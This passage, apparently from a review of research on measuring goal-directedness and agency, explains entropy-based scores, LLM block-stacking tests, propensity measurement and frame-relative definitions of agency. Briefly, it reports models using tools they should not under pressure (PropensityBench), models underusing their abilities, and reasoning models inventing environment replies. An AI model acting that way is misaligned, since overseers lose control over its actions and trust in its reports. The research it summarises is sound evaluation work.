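1. Choose a utility function. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
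2. From this family of *maximum-entropy policies*, pick the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
3. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable a policy is. The most random policy is the right one to use because any other would include habits that the goal doesn't explain, such as a liking for left turns. Written out, the score is

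MEG = max over the family of the average of Σ [ln(probability the policy gives to the action taken) − ln(1 / number of possible actions)],

where the sum runs over the system's decisions and the average is over what the system really does.

For a single decision, each policy in the family chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), as in Baker and colleagues' model. When β = 0 the choice is random, and negative values describe systems that do worse than chance.

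Suppose a mouse smells cheese on the left or the right, equally often, and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The policy with β = ln 2 gives the better action a probability of e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, so it fits exactly. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and that of a random guess is ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse therefore scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. (The paper gives the first mouse an expected utility of 0.8, but with these values it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The slip doesn't affect the score.)

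| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Best-fitting β | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | −∞ | 0.69 |

We can read the score as evidence for the cheese hypothesis over random choice. At 0.19 nats per trial, fifty typical trials favour it by about 15,000 to 1.

Being predictable isn't enough for a high score. A mouse that always goes right, wherever the cheese is, gets it half the time. We can predict this mouse perfectly, but not by assuming that it wants cheese, so its score for the goal of getting cheese is 0. A mouse that always gets the cheese when it's on the right, and 60 per cent of the time when it's on the left, scores 0.19. A mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on both sides gets the same score, because wanting cheese doesn't explain why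 the sides should differ.

### What MacDermott and colleagues proved

Multiplying every utility by the same number, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged because β can vary. If we fixed β at 1, the average log probability for the mouse that never misses would be −0.13. Doubling the utilities would raise it to −0.018, so the mouse would seem more strongly directed toward the cheese only because we had used larger numbers.

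The score ranges from 0 to the sum of ln(number of possible actions) over all the decisions. A system that acts uniformly at random scores 0, and one that always takes a uniquely best action reaches the maximum. That maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two actions and 6.9 for ten such choices, so we can't directly compare scores from tasks of different sizes.

These limits give odd results for Dennett's simplest cases. If a lectern can only stay where it is, its maximum is ln 1 = 0. But if we model it as choosing among four directions and staying put, and ask whether it values its position, it scores the maximum of ln 5, or 1.61 nats a step. The answer depends on which options we have listed for it. A faultless thermostat scores 0.69 nats per decision with respect to the room's temperature, exactly as much as the perfect mouse. MEG compares a goal only with random choice, so a simple mechanical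 rule that predicts the thermostat equally well does nothing to lower its score. (Orseau and colleagues' probability does take such rules into account.)

A system also scores 0 for any goal it can't influence. Suppose a mouse leaves its nest only on sunny days, and we test whether its goal is sunny weather. Its behaviour matches the weather perfectly, but the weather is the same whatever the mouse does. The most random policy that gets as much sunshine is therefore the uniform one, which predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than chance.

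Another theorem shows that if certain variables carry all the statistical connection between a system's decisions and a later outcome, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a system with a goal for next week must also appear to have one for tomorrow, so we needn't look indefinitely far ahead to find evidence of a goal.

The condition is easy to misapply. When the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a perfect mouse scores 0 for its position alone, since it goes left as often as right. Position and cheese location together meet the condition, and the mouse scores 0.69 for the pair. The theorem also means that we can't infer from a high score which outcome the mouse values for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues cut causal links to find that out.

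### When nobody knows the goal

An observer may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what it is. The extended definition scores each utility function in a set of candidates and uses the highest score. If the only variable of interest is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are in effect three candidates: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care.

A richer set of candidate goals again includes trivial ones. Every deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Orseau and colleagues addressed this by giving complicated goals less weight. MacDermott and colleagues instead let the observer restrict the utility function to variables such as the state of the world, excluding the system's own actions.

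For example, a triangle might run clockwise round a loop of four cells, with four possible moves at each step. A goal that refers to its moves ("go up here, right there") predicts every step and scores ln 4, or 1.39 nats a step. A goal that gives values only to cells can make the loop attractive, but it can't consistently favour one direction, because whatever makes the next cell better than the last at one corner makes it worse at the opposite corner. Over a long run, it can at best give each clockwise step a probability of one half, which scores ln 4 − ln 2, or 0.69 nats a step.

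The restriction works only as long as the remaining variables don't reveal the actions. If the state includes which way the triangle is facing, "face clockwise" is a goal about states, and it may again predict every step. A language model's actions are the words it produces, so MacDermott and colleagues thought we would learn little from measuring its goal-directedness towards its own text. We would have to measure it towards something the text affects.

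### Ten squares and a cliff

In tasks with many steps, the value of an action depends partly on what may happen later. The algorithm calculates these values backwards from the last step, assuming that the system will continue to choose in the same partly random way. It then adjusts β until the model policy earns the same average reward as the real system. If the goal is unknown, the algorithm also adjusts the utility function, which is represented by a small neural network. That search can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best, so its result is only a lower limit on the true score. The method also requires running different policies in the environment, so it can't be used on recorded behaviour alone.

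MacDermott and colleagues tried this in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the top row between them is a cliff. At each step, with probability 0.3, wind blows it one square up from where its move would have taken it. The goal square is worth 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

One experiment used systems that always act optimally and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

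| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Score with the goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues concluded that the score for the actual reward falls as the task gets easier, because doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies do well. The score falls from one goal square to three but rises again at four. When the goal is unknown, the score stays high because the system always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that includes only those squares predicts its path better. In the first row, the search found a score of 34.3 although the actual reward gives 37.8, so the search's lower limit can fall noticeably short in practice.

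The other experiment used systems that took a random action some fraction of the time and the best action otherwise.

| Random actions | Score for the actual reward | Score with the goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero, as they should, but the first-row score for the actual reward, 2.4, is surprisingly low. If a system has four moves and picks one at random every tenth step, a perfect model of it would still keep about three quarters of the maximum score. The score is probably lower because these systems make random moves as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas a maximum-entropy policy rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward. A few falls pull down the average reward, so only a low β matches that average, and a low β predicts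 the system's ordinary moves badly. If so, a system that has the goal may still score low because its mistakes differ from those the model predicts.

### Unlisted goals and poor eyesight

A competent system can score zero if its goal isn't among the candidates. Suppose a mouse always goes to the side with a warm lamp, and the lamp's position is independent of the cheese's. The mouse gets the cheese half the time and scores 0 for cheese, although it would score 0.69 for warmth. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of how much evidence of goal-directedness certain variables provide, and point out that a system may have goals even when those variables provide none.

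A system that consistently fails at its goal has the opposite problem. In the first table, a mouse that never gets the cheese scores as high as one that always does. This makes some sense, since missing every time isn't chance either. MacDermott and his co-authors suggested making the score negative for any system that does worse than random, but kept the unsigned version for simplicity. Neither version removes Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal, because a negative score for wanting cheese is a positive score for wanting to avoid it.

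The robot that always goes right shows several of these difficulties at once. Suppose it can't see the cheese, which is on the right nine times out of ten. Going right is the best choice, so the robot scores 0.69. If somebody moves the cheese permanently to the left, going right becomes the worst choice, but the robot's score stays the same. The signed version would fall to −0.69. By Kenton and colleagues' test, this robot is a non-agent from the start. MacDermott's group thought that measuring MEG under such interventions might combine the advantages of both methods, but left this to future work.

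Suppose a mouse always follows its nose, which identifies the correct side only 60 per cent of the time. If we treat the cheese's true location as the input to its decision, the mouse scores 0.02, almost the same as a mouse that is indifferent to the cheese. If we treat the smell as the input, the mouse always makes the best choice available to it and scores 0.69. To switch the input from location to smell, we need to know what the mouse is able to do.

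### Testing willingness separately from ability

Tests of AI systems usually record performance, which depends on both ability and effort. One common measure is the *time horizon*, the difficulty of the hardest tasks that a system completes about half the time. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the time horizon as a way to track agency without defining a goal or a belief. It considers how to define these in a way we could use for measurement an open problem.

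Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

Suppose a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, whose heights are drawn uniformly at random between 5 and 10 cm. Random pairs average 15 cm and the best pair averages 17.5 cm. If the model can measure blocks well enough to average 17.2 cm but its towers average only 16.1 cm, its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it could have achieved, which is 1.1 / 2.2, or 0.5. A model that measured less accurately and could reach only 16.1 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

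The difficult part is finding out what the model could have done. Everitt and colleagues split each task into smaller ones and tested the model on those separately. For the tower task, they had it estimate the height of a single block from noisy measurements, with no limit on how many it took, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

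There were four main tasks, each with three, four or five blocks:

- *Information gathering* is the two-block tower.
- *Cognitive effort* gives the heights and asks for two towers as equal as possible. With five blocks there are 15 ways to divide them.
- *Plan and execute* also requires the model to build the two towers. One action in five goes wrong at random, and a fifth of the replies come with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
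- The *combined task* is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

The tests, from March and April 2025, covered eight language models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but left these out of the results because they often invented the environment's replies. Models of this kind have since become standard.

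Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built poor towers. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out which towers to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to the maximum.

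The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with a few exceptions, when the researchers counted measurements or made a tower collapse and checked whether the model rebuilt it. This is some evidence that the score reflects a stable property of a model, although all the tasks involved stacking blocks.

### Are the models slacking?

Language models can perform worse in long conversations, which might explain the results even if the models didn't lack effort. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the same work themselves, so length was not the main cause, though it did seem to affect Gemini 1.5 Flash.

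A more serious alternative is that combining skills is itself a skill. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language-model agents, reports that models which get most individual steps right often fail the whole task. Everitt's group found from the transcripts that the models it tested nearly always knew how the parts fitted together. This weakens the alternative, but a model can know the plan and still be unable to keep track of it, and the score counts that failure as a lack of goal-directedness.

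The method also assumes that models use more of their ability on small tasks than on large ones. If a model underperformed equally on both, the method would underestimate its ability and score its goal-directedness as perfect. The score also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Training may have taught the model another goal, such as keeping its answers short, and taking one measurement per block may serve that goal quite well.

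In a short online comment titled *GDM paper*, Thomas Kwa objected that the tests were already too easy, since Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95 per cent and even GPT-4 scored over 70. Such a test can't show whether later models are more goal-directed. He also noted that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts whose results predict the result of the whole. Both points seem right, and the first is more pressing now that models are much stronger.

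If effort is part of the explanation, encouragement should help. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, though they stayed well below what its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry in five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Discouraging prompts reliably reduced effort and quality, while promises of money or threats of punishment had mixed effects. The models also rated their motivation for each task from 0 to 100. These ratings predicted which of two tasks a model would choose and correlated with the quality of its work at between 0.33 and 0.41. But the type of task accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in the ratings, so the models may simply have given high ratings to the kinds of task they do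 well.

### Too much of a tendency

On Everitt's scale, more goal-directedness always means better performance. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that tendencies generally work differently from abilities, because a system can have too much of one. In the usual model of ability, the chance of success on a task keeps rising with ability θ, following the curve σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), b is the task's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. For a tendency they multiply two such curves:

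chance of success ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

Success is likely only if θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If u is infinite, the formula reduces to the one for ability. For example, a system might have to choose between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, $15, but both a reckless system and a very cautious one will fail to choose it.

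One study used prompts to raise or lower four tendencies, including risk aversion but not goal-directedness, in six families of language models. Estimates of these tendencies from one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks, and tendencies and abilities together predicted it better than either alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) supplies further rubrics and test questions for this method. Wording remains a problem for any such measure. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models under pressure will use tools they shouldn't, and changing only the tools' names raised the rate at which OpenAI's o4-mini did so from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent.

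### Wrong moves on a wrong map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal representation of its task instead of estimating its ability from smaller tasks. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square in grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. In open grids every move was optimal, but in the most maze-like ones only 66.6 per cent were. Judged by behaviour alone, the model would seem less goal-directed when there were walls.

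The researchers trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions had about 70 per cent of cells correct and usually placed the goal within two squares of its real position. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed grid. This suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

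That percentage probably overstates the case. In open parts of a grid, two of the four moves often bring the walker closer to the goal, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, so the classifier was missing some information the model had. The researchers altered the internal activity at single layers, at the positions where the classifier had found the map, but the model's moves didn't change. They have not yet shown that the model uses this map to choose its moves.

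Arghal and colleagues also placed a key in some grids that had no door. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of them, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from texts about games that keys lead to progress. An observer who counted the goal square as the model's only goal would record these moves as random errors.

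## How the verdict depends on the level of description

An observer who added the key to the list of possible goals would judge those moves quite differently, although the model had behaved exactly the same. The verdict on agency can change with at least four things, which we have to settle first: which variables to describe, how finely to describe them, which rival descriptions to allow, and how much calculation we can do.

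If we draw the causal graph of the mouse on the ice without the cheese, the algorithm of Kenton and colleagues labels the mouse's position a utility, because the mouse still adapts to the ice and nothing in the graph comes after its position. The mouse then seems to want the right-hand square for its own sake. If we include the cheese but leave out the mouse's choice, the algorithm labels the position a decision. Kenton and colleagues accepted that the labels depend on the choice of variables, which they called a frame, and held that a variable is a decision or a utility only relative to a frame.

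The verdict depends partly on how fine a description is (its *grain*), because the parts of a system may be several agents when we describe them separately and a single agent when we merge them. It also depends on the rival descriptions, because agency often depends on a comparison. In the corridor with a corner, for example, the odds in favour of an agent fell sharply once the mechanical description took account of walls. Finally, it depends on what the observer can calculate. A rival description that nobody can work through is no use for prediction, but a Martian who could follow every cell in a Game of Life pattern that plays chess would not need to look for White's best move.

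### One agent or two

Many reinforcement-learning programs consist of an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor learns to choose the action the critic rates highest, and the critic learns to match its predictions to the actual rewards. Kenton and colleagues analysed a version in which the actor makes only one choice. The action A affects the state of the world, S, which determines the reward, R. The critic produces a list of predictions, Q, with one for each action, and Q(A) is its prediction for the chosen action. The actor's utility is Q(A), and the critic's is −(R − Q(A))², which is zero when the prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise.

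Suppose there are two levers. The left releases two pellets and the right releases five. Once the actor and critic have finished learning, the critic predicts 2 and 5, and the actor pulls the right lever. Somebody then rewires the left lever to release eight. To test the actor, the algorithm holds everything else fixed, including the critic's predictions of 2 and 5, so the actor keeps pulling the right lever. To test the critic, the algorithm can make the actor pull the left lever, and the critic then changes its prediction from 2 to 8. The algorithm therefore finds two agents, an actor whose goal is a high prediction and a critic whose goal is an accurate one, and neither has the goal of getting pellets.

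If both parts can learn again, and the actor occasionally tries the left lever, the critic's prediction for that lever rises to 8 and the actor switches to it. Together, they have changed their behaviour to get more pellets. Kenton and colleagues also drew a coarser graph, containing only the action, the state and the reward, in which a single agent acts to get the reward. They considered it an accurate but less detailed description of the same program.

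A different single-agent graph, which is plausible but mistaken, treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the critic's surroundings. Researchers often analyse such graphs by looking for paths from an agent's decision to its utility, on the grounds that an agent has a reason to control only what lies along them. In this graph, the path from the critic's predictions to its score doesn't pass through the state of the world or the reward. The predictions do affect the world, but only by changing what the actor learns, which an ordinary causal graph leaves out. Someone using this analysis would therefore conclude that the program isn't trying to influence the world, when in practice it pulls levers to get pellets. In 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned this kind of analysis because of such a graph.

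The correct two-agent graph avoids the mistake, but it doesn't make the influence easy to see either, because the usual analysis handles only one agent at a time. We would need a way to analyse what the actor and critic influence jointly. The usual analysis gives the right answer for the coarser graph.

### Whether a coarser description is faithful

When physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, they coarse-grain it, grouping together all the arrangements of molecules that share those two values. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) interprets the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels the same way. The *implementational* level specifies the hardware. The *algorithmic* level groups together all hardware that carries out the same procedure, and the *computational* level groups together all procedures that compute the same function. On this reading, the actor and critic belong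 to the algorithmic level. A program that picked the best lever by another method would have a different algorithmic description but the same computational one.

Abel and colleagues compare Marr's levels with Dennett's three stances, since both Marr and Dennett thought we should match the level of description to what we want to understand. The comparison is helpful but loose. Saying that a system adds two numbers describes it at the computational level without mentioning beliefs or goals. We can also take the intentional stance at a finer grain, as when we say that the actor wants high predictions and the critic wants accurate ones, so choosing a stance doesn't determine the grain.

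Kenton and colleagues did not argue that their coarser graph was a faithful description. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) supplied an argument in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Their test requires two translations, one from the values of the detailed variables to those of the coarse variables, and one from changes in the detailed mechanisms to changes in the coarse mechanisms. The coarse model is faithful if making a change in the detailed model and translating the result always gives the same probabilities as translating the change first and making it in the coarse model.

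In the lever example, if we raise the left lever's payout to eight in the detailed model and let the actor and critic settle, the actor now pulls the left lever. If we raise the reward for "left" to eight in the coarse model, its single reward-seeking agent also pulls the left lever. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the coarse model of a one-step actor-critic program passes the test.

However, the translation doesn't have to cover every change. Suppose someone freezes the critic's predictions at 2 and 5 before rewiring the lever. The actor will keep pulling the right lever for five pellets, whereas an agent that sought reward would pull the left one for eight. The coarse model contains no critic, so this change has no counterpart in it and isn't part of the test. Jørgensen and colleagues thought that any further rules about which changes to translate would have to come from the context.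 The single-agent description is therefore reliable when the whole program is retrained, but it misleads anyone who tampers with only the actor or the critic.

### Countries as agents

People often say that a country wants something, and Jørgensen and colleagues used their method to measure how good a description this is. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country voting on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

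aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is their own country's pollution and Q is the world total. The numbers a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen and determine how much they benefit from pollution at home, how quickly that benefit runs out, and how much the world total harms them.

In the coarse model, each country is a single agent with a utility function of the same form and coefficients A, B and D. If every country does what is best for it given what the others do, its pollution is

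q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

If A/B is 12 and D/B is 0.2 for all five countries, each pollutes 3 units and the total is 15. If a tax then lowers A/B to 8 in one country, that country cuts its pollution to 1.2, the other four raise theirs to 3.2, and the total falls to 14. Calculating this takes a few lines of arithmetic, whereas the detailed model may require a computationally intensive search for an outcome in which none of the thousand voters would gain by voting differently.

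The researchers repeatedly changed the citizens' preferences in the detailed model. They trained a neural network to translate each change into new values of A/B for the countries, then compared the coarse model's pollution predictions with the actual results. Their baseline was a prediction of no change.

| Voting rule | Error, countries as agents | Error, no change | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
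| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule chooses the level with the highest total value to the citizens and charges each citizen for the loss their vote imposes on the others. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each individual function, so the country behaves like one very large citizen. Under the random-dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides for everyone, so the country has no stable preference.

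These results suggest that whether a country is usefully described as an agent depends on how it votes, which is a fact about the country. But "nothing will change" is a weak baseline. The experiment didn't include a statistical formula relating taxes to pollution, which might predict just as well without mentioning what countries want. The verdict also depends on how we define rationality. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a group that isn't a collective agent if we assume that agents take one another's policies as fixed, but is one under a different assumption, such as that agents expect others to respond to what they do.

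### Four conditions and four commitments

Abel and colleagues turned such observations into a general argument that agency is relative to a *reference frame*. They started from a definition of agency based mainly on work by Xabier Barandiaran and others in 2009:

1. A system is an agent only if it is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal.
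2. To decide whether it is separate, we must first choose where to draw its boundary.
3. To decide whether it is the source of its actions, we must first choose a set of causal variables.
4. To decide whether it has a goal, we must first choose a principle that distinguishes meaningful goals from trivial ones.
5. To decide whether it adapts, we must first choose which changes in behaviour count.
6. Whether a system is an agent therefore depends on these four choices, which together make up the reference frame.

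The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example of how the boundary between an agent and its surroundings can shift. When someone holds a stick, we may count it as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, if a program processes its observations with a neural network, we could draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers. The choice can change which policy counts as optimal.

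The premise about actions relies on an algorithm from Kenton and colleagues, which may find an agent when a system is described with one set of variables and none when it is described with another. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its action, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. But the algorithm can't confirm either judgement until someone has chosen the variables.

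The premise about goals relies on how easily we can invent them. We could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude these goals, we need a further principle, such as simplicity, maximum entropy or Dennett's test of usefulness.

Abel and colleagues cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. For example, the camera-equipped robot that always heads for the cheese adapts if we count changes in what it does, but not if we count only changes in its rule.

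Abel and colleagues claim that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, but they claim only that some systems are agents under one plausible choice of variables and not under another. Other systems may count as agents in every plausible frame, as a healthy adult human might, or in none. The argument therefore shows that anyone who measures agency has to specify a frame, but not that every verdict would change in some other reasonable frame.

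They acknowledged that their argument was purely philosophical and left a formal definition of a frame and a proof of their claim to future work. This gap is significant because we can't prove that two plausible frames disagree about a system without defining what a frame is and what makes one plausible.

### Needing a choice and choosing arbitrarily

Abel and colleagues describe the commitments in a frame as arbitrary. This could mean only that a system's inputs and outputs don't determine which commitments to make, or it could mean that no commitment is better than any other. The argument doesn't support the second claim, which is much stronger. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is arbitrary in this stronger sense, since we can convert one to the other without losing anything. But if we leave the cheese out of the mouse's graph, we can't explain why the mouse changes direction when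 someone moves the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that include what we care about and whatever an agent might use to influence it. We should know how to measure and change each variable. Its possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another, so "the mouse has the cheese" and "the mouse has no cheese" should not be separate variables. This advice leaves plenty of room for judgement, but it rules out many graphs.

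Our reasons for attributing particular goals to a system may also come from outside its behaviour. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) separates a system's dynamics, which we can test experimentally, from the set of outcomes that count as good for it, which the observer supplies. An engineer can take that set from a robot's specification. A biologist can treat it as a stand-in for a hypothesis about an organism's evolutionary history, and that hypothesis may be wrong. Two observers can still attribute different norms and beliefs to the same system, but they may have grounds for preferring one attribution to the other.

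Redescription also has limits. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent *trivial* if its policy stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms. This lets them set aside systems that count as agents only because someone has given them a constant utility function. They proved that merging parts can't create a non-trivial agent if no part ever changes its rule and the coarse model preserves every difference in what the merged parts respond to. For example, we can describe three thermostats with fixed wiring as one heating system, but under these conditions the combined system still won't adapt its policy.

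### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further than Abel's group and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They object to MacDermott and colleagues' measure, MEG, and to attempts to detect goals inside a system.

Some of the objections concern odd cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse looking for cheese can't be distinguished from one wandering at random. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG gives a score of 0 in both cases, as long as we assign the same utility to every route. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score in these cases, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. But MacDermott's group intended the score to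 measure evidence, and a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also thought such problems would be easy to fix.

The objection about how finely to specify goals is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, to eat it now or to keep it for later, or only to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. However precisely we describe a goal, we can always add another condition and ask whether the agent wants that too. We can test only some of these possibilities, for instance by swapping the cheese for a different kind.

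Smith and colleagues drew a milder conclusion, that the same problem with beliefs limits how specific an attribution can be but does not make it meaningless. This seems the better response. If the mouse has never encountered buffalo cheese, there may be no answer to whether it wants some, but we can still be confident that it wants the cheese in front of it more than the empty square.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the mathematics breaks down when agents respond to each other. They imagine two mice that each watch the other's decision while making their own. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to think. The causal graph then contains a loop, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. The loop arises partly because the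 mice observe each other and decide simultaneously. If each saw only the other's previous move, a graph of successive moves would have no such loop, although the reasoning would remain hard. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a property may exist even if we can't measure it within a given model.

Goals can also be hard to identify by looking inside the system. Two mice may pursue cheese through quite different brain processes, so a detector trained on one could fail on the other. A mouse may also be looking for cheese while representing it only as something yellow, in which case part of what makes cheese its goal lies outside its head. Animals may not represent a goal at all. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice whose brain activity tracked their progress through a task with a regular structure, which was enough to guide them to different goals.

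Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether neural networks encode goals directly. They used up to 1,000 small networks, each of which had learned one of two simple sorting tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and the researchers concluded that networks don't encode goals directly.

This experiment provides only weak evidence about goals. The networks sorted points into two groups and didn't act on anything. Each had learned its task, so feeding it sample points would presumably show which task it had learned. If so, the information was in the weights, and the classifiers failed to extract it. Researchers who look for goals also usually examine a network's activity while it works, as Arghal and colleagues did when they reconstructed the model's map of its grid.

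Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a particular model fits a system. They accepted such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers make their assumptions clear. They preferred to observe how AI systems behave in realistic simulations, including how persistently they act and whether they respect norms. But somebody would have to decide what counts as persistence, and over what period, so simulations need a frame as well.

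### Better and worse frames

How well a model fits a system can be an objective fact, even though it depends on the model chosen. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h, their speed is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Anyone who correctly measures it relative to the ground will get 105 km/h. *On The Role of Intentionality in Knowledge Representation* (2025) similarly calls intentionality "a relative property, like a potential", which we measure over some scale. Dennett took much the same view of how well the intentional stance works.

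The comparison with speed has two limits. We can convert a speed from one frame to another with an exact rule, which here is to add 100, but there is no general rule for converting one verdict on agency into another. Jørgensen and colleagues provide a partial substitute for cases where one model is a coarser version of the other. We also want to say that some descriptions of agents are worse than others, whereas the train is no worse a frame than the ground.

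Abel and colleagues suggested that Dennett's test might be formalised as a way to choose frames by their predictive or explanatory power. This is promising, but predictive power alone would always favour the most detailed physical description, so we also have to count how much computation a description takes to use. We have to fix what we want to predict, too. A graph without the cheese makes no predictions about who gets the cheese, so we can't compare it on that question with a graph that includes it. We can compare how well the two predict where the mouse goes, and the graph with the cheese should do better whenever the cheese moves. Once we have settled what to predict, which changes to consider and how heavily to count computation, we can rank frames empirically. For the actor and critic, the single-agent description will usually rank higher if we only retrain the whole program, and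 the two-agent description will rank higher if we sometimes freeze the critic.

Tsiokos (2026) tries to write out all the parts of a frame in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, a single-author preprint about very small artificial worlds. It makes no claims about goals. The observer has to specify which outside variable to watch, which coarse labels to treat as objects, how many steps ahead to look, and what policy maintains the system. To check whether the labels are stable, Tsiokos finds the most likely label a few steps after each one, then applies the same rule to that label. If the second application often changes the answer, the labels don't pick out lasting objects at this grain. In one of these worlds, all of the labels failed the check when the system couldn't repair itself, and none failed when it could.

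Tsiokos also shows how a frame can be mistaken. Suppose an outside timetable moves an object left on some days and right on others. An observer who treats the timetable as the object's own choice will count two options with distinguishable results, which gives the object log₂ 2 = 1 bit of control over the future. If the observer instead treats the timetable as part of the surroundings, the object has only one option, and so log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The observed movements are the same in both cases, but only the second figure is right. We could confirm this by altering the object in various ways and checking whether the timetable ever changes as a result.

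## Finding where an agent begins and ends

Almost every criterion for agency depends on a system's inputs and outputs, so we must first decide where the system ends. In Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, we could draw the boundary at the hand or at the tip of the stick, and the stick would move with the hand either way. This decision is so easy for a mouse in a maze that we hardly notice making it, but for a grid of cells or an ecosystem we may have no idea where to start.

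### One program with two boundaries

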